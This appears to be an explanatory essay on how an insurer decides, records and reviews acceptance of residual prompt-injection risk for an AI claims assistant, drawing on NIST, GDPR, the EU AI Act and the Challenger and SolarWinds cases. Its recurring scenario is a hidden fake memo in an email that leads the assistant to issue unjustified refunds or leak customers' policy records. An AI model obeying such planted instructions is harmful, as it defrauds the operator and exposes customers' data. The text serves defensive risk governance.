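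NIST's framework doesn't bind a British insurer, but this rule is still worth copying because a decision passed down the hierarchy tends to reach someone who can't refuse.

### Five conditions for acceptance

The argument that a leader may accept the risk has five premises:

1. The leader understands the risk well enough to decide.
2. The leader has authority over the system and its budget.
3. The organisation bears the loss.
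4. The benefit justifies the risk.
5. No law forbids it.

The first premise looks weak, because nobody knows how often criminals will attack the assistant. According to IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, even insurers have little claims history on which to base their AI policies. If insurers struggle to price this risk, the head of claims is unlikely to understand it.

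The head of claims can often decide whether to accept the risk without knowing how likely an attack is, although a company selling insurance would need that probability to set a premium. The head of claims needs to know that the payment software enforces the refund limits, that someone will read the log on Tuesday and that the insurer can afford to lose £40,000. They don't need to know whether there will be four attacks a year or forty, because they can switch off the refund tool after the first. This reasoning applies only to losses that are capped and that the insurer can survive. It doesn't apply to the policy records while the assistant can open all of them, because switching it off afterwards won't recover a leaked address.

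The second premise raises a problem when a company has several agents. Suppose five departments each run an agent on the same model, and each department head accepts a possible loss of £40,000. A criminal who finds wording that works on one agent may be able to use it on all five, so the insurer could lose £200,000 in a weekend without anyone having accepted that total. Leung and colleagues see the same problem across companies. Because companies depend on a few model providers, a single failure could cause claims at many companies at once. They consider this dependence the only new challenge to insurability in their study.

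NIST has authorising officials report their decisions upwards so that someone can see the combined risk. The head of claims can therefore accept the risk from the assistant only within the share of the total that the chief executive has set.

### Customers who did not agree

The third premise is true of the refunds but false of the policy records. If the assistant sends a customer's address to a stranger, the customer suffers most of the harm, and they never agreed to the risk.

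Organisations constantly expose people to risks without asking them. A delivery company doesn't get permission from pedestrians before sending out its vans, and the insurer already lets claims handlers open customers' files, although a con artist may one day trick a handler. NIST's framework explicitly allows an authorising official to accept risks to individuals as well as to the agency. The insurer could instead mention the assistant in its policy terms and treat a purchase as agreement, but this would be a weaker justification because few customers would read the terms and none could negotiate them.

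That reply shows that consent isn't always necessary, but the insurer still can't treat a customer's loss as its own. The delivery company has to meet safety standards that other people set, and it has to pay if a careless driver injures someone. The insurer should likewise take precautions that are a small burden compared with the harm they prevent. For example, sending answers only to the address on file would delay some of them by a day, but leaving that rule out would expose customers to serious harm.

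The head of claims may also be a poor judge of how serious the harm is. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, a paper on an early draft of that law, argues for involving more stakeholders in such judgements. The insurer could ask for comments on the design from a small group of customers, including some with reason to keep their address private. They couldn't consent on anyone else's behalf, but they might notice a danger the claims department had missed.

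### Compared with what

The fourth premise is easy to satisfy if the only alternative is having no assistant. Suppose the assistant saves £150,000 a year in staff time. After the expected refund loss of £51,000, the insurer is still £99,000 a year better off.

Now suppose the assistant may pay no more than £50 per refund and employees handle the larger ones. The saving falls to £120,000. The daily maximum falls from £10,000 to £2,500, and the expected loss falls proportionally, to about £13,000, so the insurer's net gain is £107,000. Accepting the original design would therefore have been a mistake, even though it was profitable. The head of claims should see at least one safer design alongside the proposed one, and whoever is promoting the assistant shouldn't be the only person estimating its savings.

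This calculation covers only the insurer's own money. If it also included customers' possible losses, a large enough saving could justify any leak. It is better to first decide which risks to customers are acceptable, then compare the costs of the designs that pose only those risks.

### Risks that a company may not settle alone

Under the UK and EU GDPR, an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before using personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk. If the assessment shows a high risk that the organisation can't reduce, Article 36 requires it to consult the regulator before it accepts the risk and starts using the data.

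The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), applies Article 36 to the residual risk after any safeguards. Ireland's Data Protection Commission reads the EU version the same way in *Prior Consultation*. The article's awkward wording also allows a broader reading. The UK text, under the heading *Data protection impact assessment and prior consultation*, covers any project that would be high-risk "in the absence of measures taken by the controller". Read literally, that could include a risk the company has already dealt with.

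The ICO tells the organisation within 10 days whether it has accepted the assessment for consultation. It then gives written advice within eight weeks of receiving the assessment, or 14 weeks in complex cases. These periods pause while it waits for missing information. The ICO may let the project go ahead, recommend further safeguards or issue a formal warning. If it has more serious concerns, it can restrict or ban the processing. The organisation can appeal to a tribunal against a restriction or ban.

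If the assistant can open every policy record and reply to any address, the residual risk to customers is probably high, and neither the head of claims nor the chief executive may accept it without first consulting the regulator. If engineers limit the assistant to one policy record per email and let it reply only to the address on file, the risk may no longer be high. The insurer could then decide for itself whether to accept the risk, without waiting for the regulator's advice.

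However, the insurer carries out its own assessment, and a head of claims who wants to launch next month has a reason to describe the remaining risk as medium. The data protection officer's independent advice offers some protection against this, and the regulator can ask to see the assessment after a leak. Even an honest acceptance doesn't remove the insurer's separate duty to keep personal data secure. It shows that someone made a decision, but a regulator may still find the security inadequate.

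The EU AI Act also deals with residual risk, but its scope is narrower. Article 9 (current text in the European Commission's *Article 9*) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to bring both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk to a level "judged to be acceptable". They must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then control the risks they can't eliminate. This is stricter than weighing costs against benefits, because a company can't skip a feasible improvement just because doing so would save a lot of money. The article doesn't define "acceptable". It covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it wouldn't apply to stolen refunds even if the system were high-risk.

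These duties don't apply yet. The postponement that EU negotiators agreed on in May became law on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review, and the duties for many high-risk uses now start on December 2, 2027. Article 9 probably wouldn't cover the claims assistant even then.

### A feature that arrives switched on

Suppose the supplier of the insurer's email software adds an assistant that summarises incoming messages and switches it on for every customer. The CIO finds out three weeks later. The insurer carried the risk during those weeks, but nobody there had accepted it, and the supplier couldn't accept it on the insurer's behalf. A contract that allows the supplier to add features isn't acceptance either, because nobody at the insurer knew what the assistant would read.

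NIST's framework makes the authorising official responsible for deciding whether a significant change requires a new authorisation. It also warns that changes by outside suppliers can be hard to detect, which is why the three weeks are excusable. A fourth week would be harder to excuse, because by then the CIO knows about the feature and can switch it off. Leaving it on is then a choice, but not an informed one until someone has checked what the feature can access.

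The CIO should normally switch the new feature off first and assess it afterwards. If the supplier provides no off switch, the CIO must either keep the feature or replace the company's email software, which no company can do in a week. The CIO can still reduce the risk by moving the claims inbox somewhere the feature can't read. Accepting the remaining risk can be valid even when there are few alternatives, provided the CIO has used the ones that exist.

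### A public body whose users cannot leave

A customer who dislikes the insurer's assistant can buy a policy elsewhere next year. A local council that uses a similar assistant for housing support claims can't argue that people chose its service, because they can't take their claims to another council.

The UK government's *AI Insights* guidance, updated in March 2026, states that "Failure to adequately protect our users is a breach of duty." It puts harm to users ahead of fines and damage to reputation. The guidance doesn't define adequate protection, but it accepts that systems are rarely impenetrable, so it can't mean that a public body must remove all risk.

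Refusing to use the assistant could also harm claimants who can't go elsewhere. If it would cut the wait for a payment from nine weeks to two, they would be left with the longer wait. The council can therefore accept some risk, but it should accept less than the insurer because a delayed payment can harm its claimants more. If fifty fraudulent payments use up the day's allowance, a council tenant may miss the rent, whereas the insurer's customer waits a day to be paid for a suitcase.

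The council could also let people ask for a human caseworker without losing their place in the queue. This would protect them from the assistant's mistakes but not from a leak, because a hidden instruction in a stranger's email could still make the assistant open their file. The council would have to block the assistant's access to the files of people who ask for a caseworker. It should not let the contractor that runs the service decide whether to accept the remaining risk. In US federal agencies, NIST reserves the authorising official's role for government employees.

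### A CISO asked to sign

Suppose the chief executive wants the assistant running by Friday. The head of claims has agreed, and someone sends the CISO a risk acceptance form to sign. The CISO didn't choose to automate refunds and can't pay for more claims handlers, and the launch will go ahead even if the CISO refuses to sign. The signature would only protect the people who made the decision, by letting them blame the CISO.

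Under NIST's framework, the authorising official has primary responsibility for accepting the risk. That official should therefore sign the acceptance rather than the CISO, who has a supporting role as the senior security officer.

A good argument for giving the CISO a veto over the launch is that the CISO may be the only executive who understands hidden instructions, and the head of claims may pay more attention if the launch depends on the CISO's agreement. A CISO with a real veto shares the authority to accept the risk, and can fairly share the responsibility by signing the acceptance. Without one, the CISO should instead sign a statement confirming that the assessment is accurate and that the head of claims has received it.

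The CISO remains answerable for that statement. Two American cases suggest that a CISO's personal legal risk comes from what they disclose or conceal, rather than from signing for a risk. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief of covering up a data breach. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued the software company SolarWinds and its CISO, alleging that they had misled investors about its security, but it dropped the case in 2025. Giving the head of claims an accurate warning would probably protect the CISO better than refusing to sign any risk acceptance forms.

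### The case for refusing

If an agent's remaining risk fails one of the five conditions and nobody can fix the problem, the organisation should not deploy the agent. David C reaches a similar conclusion for systems that would not be secure enough with the risk that remains. Even Mick McNeil, who runs Deliverance AI, which sells controls for AI agents to banks, told Constantin (2026) that "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection" (*Deliverance AI’s CEO says no agent platform can stop every hijacking*).

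The best-known call for refusal came from Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology. In December 2025 it told its clients to block all AI browsers, meaning web browsers with a built-in assistant that can read pages and act on them for the user. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists its reasons, including indirect prompt injection, stolen credentials and costly mistaken purchases. Gartner also worried that employees would have the browser complete their security training.

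There were good reasons to refuse here. An AI browser can act in any account the employee is logged in to, so no cap like the £200 refund limit applies to the harm it could do. The benefit was mostly convenience. A company can also unblock a browser later, but it may be unable to undo a leak caused by allowing one.

Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) called the ban futile because the technology had already spread throughout companies. Thurrott's *Gartner* points out that Microsoft Edge, the standard browser in many offices, was already an AI browser by Gartner's own definition. These objections show that a company can't block every such product by name, but it could still disable the assistant in the browsers it keeps.

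Gartner does not appear to have withdrawn the advice. Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma Browser* (2026) still cited it in March 2026, though that company sells a browser as a safer alternative. Two of the three analysts behind the advice published a guide to secure enterprise browsers in February, but these products give companies more control over browsing, so the guide doesn't contradict the ban.

The advice to ban browser assistants was meant to last only until companies could manage the risks. In Anthropic's browser tests in September, few attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded without safeguards, and none succeeded with them, so a blanket ban is harder to defend than it was a year ago. A ban still makes sense for a company that can't limit which accounts the assistant can use, or can't tell which model and safeguards the assistant is running. A company that can do both has good reason to allow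 the assistant on a few low-risk sites.

Refusing a system has risks too. Employees may turn to unapproved tools, and the claims handlers who replace the assistant can also fall for a fake memo. It is often better to refuse one permission than the whole system. McNeil says that in Deliverance's deployments, agents make recommendations and people approve anything significant. The insurer could launch the assistant with its refund tool and a set of fixed replies, but withhold access to the policy records until engineers have restricted what it can open. Until then, employees would look up each policy and confirm that the claim is covered.

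## Writing the acceptance down and keeping it current

Suppose the head of claims approves automatic refunds in a conversation with the engineering lead, and six months later an attacker takes the whole refund allowance over a weekend. The head of claims remembers agreeing to a trial with small sums, while the engineering lead remembers hearing that refunds were fine. Both could be honest, because people's memories of a decision shift once they know how it turned out.

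A written acceptance records what the head of claims knew before the loss and who made the decision. It also helps people who weren't in the conversation. A duty officer who sees thirty refunds on a Saturday night can check them against the recorded conditions, and a new head of claims can find out what risk they have taken over. Writing down a bad decision gives colleagues a chance to notice what is wrong with it, though it doesn't make the decision valid.

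### What NIST asks organisations to record

MANAGE 1.4 is the item on residual risk in NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. As worded in *Manage*, part of the framework's playbook, it calls for organisations to document negative residual risks to "downstream acquirers of AI systems and end users". NIST suggests noting which risks the organisation has accepted, transferred or barely reduced. It also suggests having a procedure for telling downstream companies and people about these risks, known limitations and requirements for safe operation.

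The insurer is an acquirer of the model, so under this guidance the provider should tell it about known weaknesses. Such disclosures may become easier to compare. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) reports that NIST published draft templates for public documentation of AI systems in July 2026.

MANAGE 1.4 is a weak basis for the insurer's own record. It defines residual risk as "the sum of all unmitigated risks", which could leave out a risk that the insurer has reduced but not removed, such as fraud within the refund limits. It covers risks to acquirers and end users, but a customer whose address leaks may be neither, because they may never have used the assistant. It also doesn't mention a signature or an expiry date.

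The NIST standard *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, from which the insurer borrowed its authorising official, lists what an authorisation must contain: the decision, its terms and conditions, an end date or a schedule for review, and any events that may trigger an earlier review. For a service that another company runs, the customer can issue a shorter "authorisation to use", consisting of a statement accepting the risk and any triggers for review. This would suit the email summariser whose supplier switched it on for everyone. The official who signs an authorisation to use has the same responsibility as one who signs a full authorisation.

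NIST is revising its AI framework. According to the page for *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. On December 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 (SI stands for "super intelligence"), which keeps a Manage function. An insurer has little reason to wait for the final text, because the security standard already covers the parts that MANAGE 1.4 leaves out.

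### A complete record

The record below is for the design with a £50 refund limit, which leaves the insurer better off than the £200 design. Engineers have also restricted which policy records the assistant can open and where it can send replies. The test results are invented, and the loss figures use the same method as the earlier estimates.

| Entry | Claims assistant |
|---|---|
| System and version | Release 2.3, on a fixed model version dated 14 September 2026. It reads emails to the claims address, opens policy records, sends template replies and issues refunds of up to £50, at most 50 a day |
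| Attack scenario | A stranger with a real policy hides a fake memo in an email, and the assistant pays a claim without evidence of damage. The stranger repeats this until the day's allowance is gone |
| Safeguards in ordinary code | The payment software enforces both limits and pays only into the account on file. The records system opens only the policy registered to the sender's address, and the mail software replies only to that address |
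| Other safeguards | The provider's guardrails. A supervisor reads the refund log every working day |
| Test evidence | 600 varied attack emails produced no refund, which gives an upper bound of 0.5% for similar attacks. Two outside testers adapted their attacks for a week and got no refund. With the model disconnected, every request with a wrong account or reply address failed |
| Remaining likelihood | Unknown for real attackers. Planning assumption: 0.5% per email, 200 emails a campaign, four campaigns a year. Each campaign then has a 63% chance of success, and the expected loss is £13,000 a year |
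| Worst outcome | £10,000 over a bank holiday weekend, with no automatic refunds left for honest customers on those days |
| People outside the company | Claimants who have to wait. Customers whose inbox someone else can read, such as a former partner, because replies may contain policy details |
| Alternatives rejected | A £200 limit: £8,000 a year worse after expected losses. An employee confirming damage before each refund: safer, but it would lose most of the £120,000 saving. Reading the log at weekends: £12,000 a year to avoid a loss of about £6,000 |
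| Conditions | The duty officer may withdraw any tool without asking. Engineers test the refund limits every month. Five near misses in a month switch off the refund tool |
| Advice received | The CISO confirms that the assessment is accurate. The data protection officer finds that the remaining risk to customers is not high |
| Accepted by | Helen Marsh, head of claims, 1 December 2026 |
| Expires | 31 May 2027. After that date the payment software rejects the assistant's requests unless the head of claims has renewed the acceptance |

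The entry on rejected alternatives matters because one decision can depend on another. Reading the log at weekends would save about £25,000 a year with a £200 limit, twice what it costs, but only half its cost with a £50 limit. If someone later proposes going back to £200, they can see from the record that the insurer also has to reconsider weekend checks. Without the reasons, a new manager would see only that the insurer had once rejected them.

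The likelihood entry is the least certain, and the record makes that plain. A reader who disagrees with the assumed success rate or number of campaigns can recalculate with another figure.

### "Prompt injection, medium, accepted"

Organisations usually track risks in a risk register, a list with a line or two for each risk. The insurer's register might contain the entry "prompt injection, medium, accepted".

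"Medium" could describe the likelihood, the loss or a mix of the two. The head of claims might read it as £5,000 and the finance director as £500,000, and they would discover the difference only after a loss. The entry also doesn't identify the system. If the insurer gives a second agent access to customers' bank details, someone could argue that the company has already accepted the risk of prompt injection for that agent too.

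An entry that reads only "Accepted" leaves out who decided and for how long. A duty officer can't tell from it whether thirty refunds in a night are within the accepted risk, and a supervisor can't tell whether reading the log is a condition or a habit. The entry also contains no prediction that later events could prove wrong.

NIST is moving its general advice away from entries like this. Its draft guidance on technology risk, announced in *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), promotes describing risk scenarios in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with risks outside technology. A short line in the register is still useful when a board has to look through two hundred risks in an afternoon. It should give the worst loss, the owner's name and the expiry date, and refer to the full record.

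### Events that reopen the decision

The insurer's head of claims should review the record again before May if any of the events in the table occurs.

| Event | What the insurer has to check |
|---|---|
| A new tool, or a wider permission | The new worst outcome, and who else it could harm |
| A new content source | Who can write to the source, and how many claims one planted instruction could affect |
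| A model update | Whether the old test results still hold |
| A published attack on a similar product | Whether the attack gets around a safeguard in the record |
| An incident, or too many near misses | Which assumption was wrong |
| A change of owner | Whether the new head of claims accepts the risk |

NIST has a similar list for federal systems, which adds changes in the supply chain and credible information that someone is targeting the organisation. It counts a change as significant only if it is likely to substantively affect security or privacy. A threshold is necessary because researchers publish attacks on AI products so often that an insurer that reopened the record for each one would soon stop reading about them. The CISO's team could screen the attacks first. For example, an attack that steals data through images in a chat window doesn't affect an assistant that sends only template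 emails, but one that gets a payment tool to misread a sum does.

When a system changes, NIST tells organisations to review only the safeguards the change affects and to reuse earlier results where they can. To do this, they need to know what has changed. According to EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a digest by an American privacy group, NIST's playbook advises keeping a database of system changes, with the reason for each one and how staff made, tested and deployed it.

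A change of owner is easy to overlook because the system stays the same. Under NIST's rules, a new authorising official reads the existing decision and the evidence behind it. If the risk seems acceptable, the official signs an updated decision and takes over responsibility. Otherwise, the official can start a fresh review, or set new conditions and let the old authorisation continue without extending its end date. A new head of claims at the insurer could therefore rely on a predecessor's judgement until May at the latest.

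A model update, for example, can change the record. Suppose the provider announces that it will withdraw the September version in February. Engineers run the same 600 emails against its replacement, and three produce a refund, so the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1.3%.

| Entry | December record | February record |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds from 600 test emails | 0 | 3 |
| Planning assumption per email | 0.5% | 1.3% |
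| Chance that a campaign succeeds | 63% | 93% |
| Expected loss per year | £13,000 | £18,500 |
| Worst outcome | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Expiry date | 31 May 2027 | 30 April 2027 |

The worst outcome is unchanged because it comes from the payment software, which the update didn't touch. The assistant would still save more than £100,000 a year after expected losses, so the head of claims can reasonably accept the new version. The head of claims also brings the expiry date forward by a month to check whether the provider has dealt with the three emails. In the vague register, the risk would have been "medium" both before and after the update, and probably nobody would have run the tests.

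### When acceptance turns into a habit

The main objection to this is that people get used to signing. They give each renewal less thought than the last, and by the fifth the form is a formality. The best-known study of how this happens examines a space shuttle programme.

In January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records of the decision to launch for her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers had first found gas damage to an O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, although the design allowed for none. They investigated, concluded that the damage was limited and that a second ring would hold, and formally classed it as an acceptable risk. Later flights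 came back with similar damage, which now looked normal. When worse damage appeared, the engineers compared it with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design.

Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance". She found that the engineers and managers mostly followed NASA's rules, which included formal reviews before every flight, although the phrase is now shorthand for people ignoring safety rules and getting away with it. In July 1985 a manager placed a constraint on further launches because of the O-rings, then waived it for each flight that followed, including Challenger's last. Regularly renewing a written acceptance therefore does not in itself protect against drift, and at NASA it was part of how the drift took place.

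*Normalization of deviance* (Luu, 2015) described the same pattern in software companies, mostly from personal experience. The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI in a December 2025 essay, quoted in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025). He argues that companies treat a model's output as reliable although the model will not consistently follow its instructions, especially when an attacker is involved. Because nothing goes wrong most of the time, he says, companies become less careful or drop human oversight, and they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

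The claims assistant could easily follow this path. Suppose each attack email has a 0.05% chance of success and two campaigns hit the assistant before the end of May. Each campaign has a 9.5% chance of success, so there is an 82% chance that the insurer loses nothing. If no criminal tries, it is certain to lose nothing. In either case, the head of claims sees a half-year without losses and receives a proposal to raise the limit to £100. After another half-year without losses, the head of claims receives a proposal for £200. Each increase looks small beside the last, but nobody has learned anything new about the assistant's resistance to attack.

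The analogy is imperfect because O-ring damage was a physical warning that engineers could measure after each flight, while an attacker can leave the assistant alone for a year and then succeed on the first day they try. A period without incidents is therefore even weaker evidence of safety for the insurer than it was for NASA. But the insurer can attack its own assistant as often as it likes to find weaknesses, which NASA couldn't do by launching shuttles until one failed.

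### Expiry dates, near misses and outside review

An expiry date helps only if the system stops when nobody renews the acceptance. Under the insurer's record, the payment software rejects the assistant's requests after 31 May, so the acceptance can't continue just because a busy manager forgets about it. But renewal can still become routine. NASA's managers had to act to lift the constraint, and they came to do so routinely. To guard against this, the insurer could require the head of claims to attach new test results and compare the proposed limits with those in both the first and latest records. A request to raise a limit from £100 to £200 would then appear as a fourfold increase on what the insurer originally accepted.

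NIST allows organisations to drop the end date if their monitoring is good enough to keep the authorising official informed. The official must still confirm at set intervals that the risk is acceptable. This avoids a large review on an arbitrary date, and it works for weaknesses that show up in routine monitoring. Monitoring the claims assistant shows which attacks people have tried, but not how the assistant would cope with a new one, so an end date that forces new tests is safer.

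For the insurer, a near miss is a harmful request that the model produced and a later safeguard blocked. If the payment software rejects twelve attempts in a month to pay accounts that aren't on file, the insurer loses no money, so its financial records won't show the attempts. But the insurer can learn from the rejections that attackers are active and that the model sometimes obeys them.

Counting near misses can backfire. In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people who knew of earlier near misses tended to treat them as successes, and were more willing to take the risk again than people without that information. The record therefore sets the threshold in advance, so that the refund tool is switched off after the fifth rejected request, before anyone can argue that the safeguards worked. Aviation's experience is more encouraging. NASA has collected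 confidential reports of near misses from pilots and others since 1976, and flying has become much safer since then, although better aircraft and training had a lot to do with it.

The count will also be incomplete. A fraudulent refund to the suitcase stranger's own account on file passes every check, so it is never counted as a near miss. A supervisor could catch some of these by checking a random sample of paid refunds for evidence of damage. Counts that rely on people coming forward are even less reliable. Crosley reports in *Deploy and Defend* that, in HiddenLayer's 2026 survey, 31% of respondents didn't know whether they had suffered an AI breach, and 53% admitted to withholding reports of one.

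Outside reviewers may question what the claims department has come to see as normal, but they need real independence, as NASA's shuttle programme shows. NASA set up a new safety office after the Challenger disaster, yet over the years it grew used to foam striking the shuttle at launch. After Columbia was lost in 2003, investigators found that the safety staff were still funded by the programmes they were supposed to check. NIST asks for assessors with no actual or perceived conflict of interest. The insurer could have its internal auditors choose the testers and pay them from a budget that the head of claims doesn't control.

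There seems to be no study that compares companies using these three measures for AI with companies that don't, so the case for them rests on reasoning and on other industries. The case is strongest for the automatic stop, because it still works when drift has reduced the attention that the other two depend on.

### The record as evidence

A signed record may also end up in front of a court or regulator. In 2020, intruders used SolarWinds' Orion product to reach many of the company's customers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later quoted an internal "Risk Acceptance Form" from September 2020 in its complaint against SolarWinds, as the law firm Alston & Bird (2023) noted. The form warned of "the risk of legacy issues in the Orion Platform". According to CRN's *SEC*, it was marked for the attention of the CISO, Timothy Brown, among others, and also warned that engineers could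 not keep up with incoming security issues. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corporation and Timothy G. Brown*, which announced the charges, alleged that Brown knew of the company's risks but failed to resolve them or, at times, to raise them far enough within the company.

In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds, leaving a narrow set of fraud claims about the company's security disclosures, according to Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025). The SEC dropped those claims in November 2025 and can't bring them again. But its *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes the decision as an exercise of the agency's discretion that doesn't necessarily reflect its position on other cases, so companies can't treat it as assurance that such forms are harmless.

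A cautious lawyer might conclude that the insurer should write less, because the record above would sound bad if it were read out after a loss. An opposing lawyer would quote the line about weekends, which shows that the insurer knew nobody would read the log on Saturdays and left it that way to save £12,000 a year.

Leaving the line out wouldn't have hidden the decision. The complaint against SolarWinds also drew on an engineer's 2018 email, internal presentations and Brown's testimony. The insurer's staff will have discussed weekend checks in emails too, probably with less care than in a formal record. Under UK and EU data protection law, the insurer must also be able to show that it complies, which is hard without documents. A full record at least lists the £12,000 alongside the £6,000 the checks would have saved, and shows that the insurer had lowered the refund limit first.

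The greater danger is a record that contradicts what the company tells other people. If the insurer's website promises that a person reviews every claim, but the head of claims has signed off on automatic refunds, the record proves that the promise was false. The insurer should correct the website. Whoever prepares the record should check it against the insurer's public statements and what the insurer has told its regulators and its own insurance company.

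A broadly worded record can also protect its signatory too well. A head of claims who signs for "all risks arising from prompt injection" could point to the form whatever happened, much as the executives in the earlier example wanted to point to the CISO's signature. Marsh's record gives narrower cover because it accepts a loss of only up to £10,000, under stated conditions. If the assistant causes a £60,000 loss because someone raised the limit and nobody reopened the record, Marsh's signature doesn't cover the extra £50,000, and investigators can ask who raised the limit and whether Marsh knew.
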